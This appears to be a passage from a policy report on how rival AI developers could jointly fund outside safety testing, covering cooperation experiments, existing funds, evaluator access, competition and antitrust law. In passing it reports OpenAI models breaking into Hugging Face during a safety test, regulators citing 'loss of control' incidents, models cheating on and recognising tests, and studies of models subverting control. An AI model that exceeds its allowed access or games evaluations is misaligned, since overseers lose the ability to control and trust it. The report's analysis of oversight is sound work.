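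### Groups that settle into high or low cooperation

Groups that play under the same rules can settle at very different levels of cooperation. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, studied 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. They played ten rounds of a linear game in fixed, anonymous groups of five. In each round, every player received 12 lempiras and could contribute any amount of it. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided the total equally among the group, so each lempira a player gave returned only 0.4 lempiras to that player.

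The villagers gave just over 7 lempiras on average at first and about 6 by the end, whereas a purely selfish player in a single round would give nothing. The number who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, or from about 6 to 9 percent, and the number who gave at least half fell from 1,527 to 1,250. The number who gave everything stayed between 218 and 237.

After the third round, a split became visible that these averages don't show. Some players settled into high contributions and others into low ones, and few switched afterwards. Those who did switch went from high to low more often than from low to high. Groups were very likely to finish with high contributions if about 60 percent of their players, or three out of five, gave more than average in the first few rounds.

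This fits the folk theorem, which allows for both outcomes. The villagers did not know how many rounds they would play, so they could not plan to stop contributing in the last one. But the split does not prove that early contributions caused later ones. Generous people tend to remain generous, so a group that happened to include three of them would contribute a lot throughout, even if nobody influenced anyone else.

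Papamichalis and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations statistically, using villagers' random assignment to groups and their behaviour in earlier rounds. They estimate that when the other members' average contribution rose by one lempira, a player gave about one lempira more in the next round. If that estimate is right, the first years of a testing programme could matter more than later ones, and an organiser should secure several committed developers before inviting the rest.

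A threshold makes it more dangerous to start with few contributors. In the villages, a group with two generous members still produced some benefit that the others could see and respond to, whereas a testing programme with two payers would not run.

### What carries over to AI developers

The small stakes are perhaps the least serious limitation. The Honduran villagers earned between 98 and 290 lempiras, or roughly two to six days' income, and still contributed. Papamichalis and colleagues cite Kocher and colleagues (2008), who found that higher stakes alone do not increase cooperation. But none of these experiments involved sums that could affect whether a business survived.

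A greater difference is that the players were individuals spending money the experimenters had given them. Someone may contribute out of kindness, habit or dislike of being the odd one out. A company's managers have to justify the payment to their board and investors, who may ask why a competitor is not paying. The share of conditional cooperators in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence about companies, and the experiments may overstate how generous companies would be. But companies can negotiate, exchange written commitments and employ people to work out the details. The students in Singapore and the villagers in Honduras could do none of this, so the experiments may also understate how well companies could coordinate.

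Marks and Croson's players all valued the good equally, whereas developers value safety testing differently. Feige reviews how success in threshold games varies with the value of the good, the number of players, refunds, rebates, communication and differences between players. A testing programme would differ from any one experiment in most of these respects, so no laboratory success rate can be used to forecast its success.

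The experiments provide only a limited test of the sceptics' argument because their groups are small. If each player is willing with probability 0.8, the detectability measure Δ is 0.64 in a group of three and 0.41 in a group of five, compared with 0.10 in a group of 100. Each player's choice is much more likely to matter in the small groups that experimenters prefer, so success there does not contradict a theorem about large groups. A direct test would have to use threshold games with private types and many more players, and compare sessions where the cost stays fixed with sessions where it grows with the group.

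The experiments also provide little evidence about patience. Thirty rounds in Singapore took about two hours, and a player who lost a round's earnings could win them back within minutes. A developer that loses a year of testing has to wait another year, during which it may release several models, change its leadership or run out of money. The games did not test whether companies that join would be patient enough to keep paying, though the discount factors this requires may be modest in theory.

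## How AI safety testing is paid for now, and how far the models fit

AI companies already pool some money for safety research, but outside testing of their AI systems mostly depends on separate agreements, each between one company and one evaluator. The companies have not yet shared one large bill for testing, so the best available way to check the cost-sharing models is to compare their assumptions with the industry as it is.

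### Common funds and separate contracts

The nearest thing to a joint programme is the AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in October 2023. It has raised more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and donors such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund pays for independent research, including work on standard tests that outsiders can run. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the second round gave more than $5 million in total to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. One grant went to SecureBio to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm.

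The Forum, which now runs the fund, is an industry body. Its members finance it through fees and their representatives make up its operating board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists Amazon and Meta among the Forum's members, but the Forum does not name either company as a supporter of the fund.

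The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, combines public money with money from rival companies in its Alignment Project. The project awarded £27 million to 60 research projects in its first round, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). The money funds research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), not tests of particular models. OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also backed the project. Amazon's support shows that a company can stay out of one fund without being a free rider.

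Taxpayers fund the UK institute itself and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A government comes close to the dependable funder that Sugaya and Wolitzky describe, because companies cannot opt out of taxes. But public funding does not guarantee access to AI companies' models. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the White House's framework for AI companies is voluntary.

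Many evaluators also rely on philanthropy. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that placing a charity between companies and evaluators makes the evaluators independent. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also finance the charities, and that staff move freely between companies, charities and evaluators. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

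Philanthropic money may also run short. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce face funding difficulties, according to newmoney's *Η ασφάλεια της AI απέναντι στα συμφέροντα μιας αγοράς τρισ*. The same article reports that investors put $40 million into Vals AI, which measures how well AI systems do specialised work. Businesses will pay to know which system does their work best, but a test for dangerous abilities mostly benefits people who are not the tester's customers.

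Other evaluators accept money from the companies they test. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. The contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to keep the company's information confidential and get its written approval before publishing. An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still need its permission to publish. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

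### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie's common fund, the AI Assessment Fund, would replace contracts of this kind. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at 2025 levels came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. One company's contribution could therefore match everything the AI Safety Fund had raised. Koivula and Tlaie compare the sum to what large American companies pay for financial audits. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first contributors together and provide the initial money, and philanthropists could add to it.

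An independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society, would run the fund and choose the assessors. To qualify, assessors would need good security and experience of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). An assessor working with a single company would have to move on after a set period, and all assessors would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie have in mind the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud.

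Keeping such a fund independent could be difficult. The proposal cites the AI Safety Fund's first administrator, the independent Meridian Institute, as a precedent. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then. A fund meant to outlast its administrator would need a rule for choosing a new administrator.

The proposal also does not fully solve free riding. It sets no minimum number of contributors and no penalty for a company that declines, so no company's payment would be decisive. Its formula charges companies according to their capital spending rather than their benefit. A developer that rents its computing power has little such spending and would owe little, however much it gained from the tests. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to companies that undergo credible assessments. That would give each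 company a private reason to support testing, as insurance already does for nuclear operators. However, they acknowledge that AI risks may be too widespread for ordinary insurance to work well.

### Too little time, computing power and staff

In 2026, some testers had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often had to share one restricted connection to a model and reached its usage limit before they could finish a thorough evaluation. Larger tests also used more computing power, which made some too expensive to run.

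Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test would require him to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of the AI Safety Fund's $10 million. Like other fixed costs, this one would be worth paying once for the whole industry.

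There was also a shortage of staff. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. The three outside researchers who investigated spent only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'.

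More money would not solve all of this. Outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with companies because access is voluntary, and that this dependence leads to short deadlines and restricted connections. He also warned that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the science of testing and the testers' independence.

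### Promises to let evaluators in

Some evaluators argue that testing should start during training, because a model can do harm before its release, as an OpenAI model did. That would require evaluators to work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

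Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In November, OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its agreements with four evaluators, ITPro reports.

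Those agreements differ widely in scope. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

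Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea comes from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who compared the body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to that authority, and a government agency supervises it. The Information reports that the AI companies want to launch their body by early 2027 without government oversight, so it would have no obvious way to make an unwilling developer join.

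Members of the Frontier Model Forum have also published a joint method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The method scores a jailbreak by what it lets an attacker do and how easy it is to find and use. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes the first version, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026. Anyone can read the method, so it is a pure public good, but it is cheap compared with testing the models themselves.

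| Arrangement | Do several companies pay into it? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Yes, with philanthropists | Research grants |
| Alignment Project | Yes, with governments | Research grants |
| AI Assessment Fund (proposed) | Yes, if companies adopt it | Outside assessments of companies' models |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | No, each company makes its own agreements | Assessments of one company |
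| White House accord | No, each company makes its own promises | Internal controls and outside audits |
| Planned standards body | Possibly, if its members share the costs | Tests before release |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework | Only through the Forum's fees | A published rating method |

### How well the worked example fits

The worked example has ten developers, but the number that matter most is probably smaller. The Forum had six members when Felstead listed them, six companies signed the accord, and three are planning the standards body. If six developers faced the same cost of 60, and the programme was still worth 20 to each, the lowest workable quota would be 5. The programme would then run about 66 percent of the time, almost as often as with ten developers. However, a willing developer would gain exactly as much by hiding as by joining, so even the smallest additional cost of joining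 would make hiding the better choice.

Real developers are also far from equal. Koivula and Tlaie's formula would have charged the largest spender among the top companies about five times as much as the smallest. Suppose the programme is worth 60 to each of two large developers and 10 to each of eight small ones, which keeps the total at 200. The two large developers could pay 30 each and gain 30 each. If the programme ran only when both joined, each would be decisive whenever the other was willing, and the programme would run 64 percent of the time. That is close to the rate ten equal developers achieve with a quota of 8, and the small developers would pay nothing.

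The models' assumption of a sharp threshold fits worst. The AI Safety Fund had enough money for 11 grants, and with half as much it could have awarded five or six, so no contributor to such a fund is decisive. A common fund could create a threshold by instead collecting refundable pledges for a secure facility.

The costs of testing are partly fixed, as the example assumes, but the newest form is labour-intensive. Apollo's pilot amounts to two person-years of work at one company. Doing the same at ten companies would take 20 person-years from a small pool of qualified people.

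The value of joint testing to each company is the hardest thing to estimate. OpenAI has a strong private reason to reassure the public. California sued it in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. When OpenAI signs its own agreements, it gets most of the benefit of any reassurance they produce, but if it paid into a common fund, some of the credit would go to the other contributors. A company may therefore spend heavily on its own evaluators and still give little to a joint programme.

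The Forum names the AI Safety Fund's supporters but does not list how much each gave. Even if it published the amounts, they would not show how much each company helped the testers.

### Paying a share and withholding access

Testers need models, internal data and conversations with staff, which money cannot replace. A company can visibly pay its full share into a joint account and then offer an older model, leave out some of its training records or make its best-informed engineers unavailable. It can usually give a respectable reason, such as security or protecting trade secrets. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason is genuine, because they would have to see the withheld material to judge whether it mattered.

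Under its agreements, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, and it selects the employees Apollo's staff may interview, according to Mother Jones. If other employees approach the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back.

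A threshold on payments does nothing to solve this problem. Suppose all ten developers pay 6. Each developer that fully opens its models adds 2 to the programme's value for every developer, so the programme is worth 20 to each if all ten do so. Opening up costs a developer 5 in staff time and the risk of leaks.

A developer that pays but withholds access saves 5 and loses 2, so it gains 3 whatever the others do. If all ten withhold access, the account still holds the full 60, but the tests are worth nothing and each developer ends the year 6 worse off. If all ten opened their models, each would gain 9. The payments form a threshold game, but access forms a linear game like those in the experiments.

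Repeating the programme encourages developers to give access only if withholding can be discovered. Suppose the developers agree to end the programme permanently if they discover that one of them has withheld access. If they always discover it, a developer will keep giving access as long as its discount factor is at least 0.25. If they discover it only one year in twenty, that threshold rises to 0.87.

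Apollo has negotiated terms that make withholding easier to see. It can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. A joint programme could require every member to accept the same terms, and count a developer towards the quota only after evaluators confirmed that they had received the agreed access. Evaluators would need to be secure enough to refuse that confirmation, which is another reason to have a fund pay them.

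### When a rival's delay is profitable

In the worked example, a developer cares only about its own benefit and its own payment. AI companies also compete for customers and for the lead in research, so a delay at one company can benefit another. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and warned that even if one lab wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up". A White House official told Curi that worried companies have every right and ability to throttle their own models. But a company that did so alone would give its competitors an advantage.

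Joint testing would create the same problem if members had to finish the tests before releasing a model while outsiders could release theirs immediately. Under a quota of 8, joining is worth only 0.96 a year more than hiding. Suppose that whenever the programme runs, each member loses some business to delays, and the developers that stayed out divide that business equally. A developer that hides would then avoid the delay and gain some of what the members lose. Not all willing developers will join if each member loses more than about 0.32 a year this way, which is less than 2 percent of what the programme is worth to a willing developer.

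A higher quota would leave fewer outsiders to profit. With a quota of 9, joining would be worthwhile as long as each member lost less than about 2.1 a year, but the programme would run only 38 percent of the time. The members could also try to shorten the delay by starting the tests during training. The most direct solution is to apply the same delay to every developer, but only a government can impose it on those that would not agree.

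The effect could be the opposite if customers cared about testing. A bank or hospital might prefer a model that had passed, which would move business towards members and make the programme easier to sustain. Which effect is larger depends on whether buyers value a test result more than an earlier release. The more intense the race, the more developers will worry about the delay. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, but Curi reports that some people thought this unlikely for this reason.

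### Whether competitors may cooperate

The second omission is antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

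Felstead thinks that courts would probably uphold most joint safety testing under the rule of reason, but that the uncertainty alone can deter companies. An investigation costs money and damages a company's reputation even if the company wins. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from going further. Anthropic has asked for guidance on which forms of cooperation the law permits.

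The risk of a joint programme depends on what its members agree to. Jointly funding test methods is among the safer arrangements. The risk rises if members exchange release dates or pricing plans, which could help them compete less vigorously, or if they agree not to undercut each other so that all can afford the tests. It is greatest if they agree to halt work on models that fail.

Alaga and Schuett proposed such a halt in 2023, and Felstead considers four versions of it. A company that pauses by its own choice makes no agreement and runs little antitrust risk. If companies contract with each other to pause, a court may treat the contract as an illegal limit on output. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, promising to pause when the auditor reports a failure at any of them. This may still look like coordination, although an independent auditor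 and objective tests would help the companies' defence. Pausing because a law requires it does not violate antitrust law.

These legal costs can make a quota fail if each developer has to pay its lawyers before it knows whether the quota will be met. Under a quota of 8, a bill equivalent to 0.96 a year would cancel the whole advantage of joining. It would also add to the self-fulfilling pessimism that Tabarrok describes.

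### Legal remedies and their limits

Congress could build on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law that encourages joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason. Members that notify the government can also limit any damages they owe to the actual harm, instead of three times that amount. Felstead expects the act to cover much joint testing already. But its main protection applies only to companies carrying out a contract, and it excludes agreements that restrict output. He proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

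Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for companies that exchange information or assistance to deal with risks from frontier AI models. The exemption would give companies more certainty than the research act, but a broad one could also protect companies that use safety as a pretext to weaken competition, a serious concern in an industry that already shows signs of concentration. The draft would let the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Both remedies need legislation, and Felstead expects congressional gridlock to make that difficult.

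The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could act sooner by issuing guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The old guidelines presumed some ventures lawful, for example if the partners together held no more than 20 percent of the market or at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. Neither test would help much when most of the leading developers belong to the same venture, so new guidelines would need a separate rule for safety work. Guidance would give incomplete protection, because customers and competitors could still sue and a later administration could reverse it.

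Developers can already ask the Department of Justice how it would respond to a specific plan. Felstead considers this more burdensome than general guidance, but it suits a programme whose terms are settled in advance. The developers could submit in one request the quota, the formula for sharing the cost and the limits on exchanging information, then decide whether to join after the department replied.
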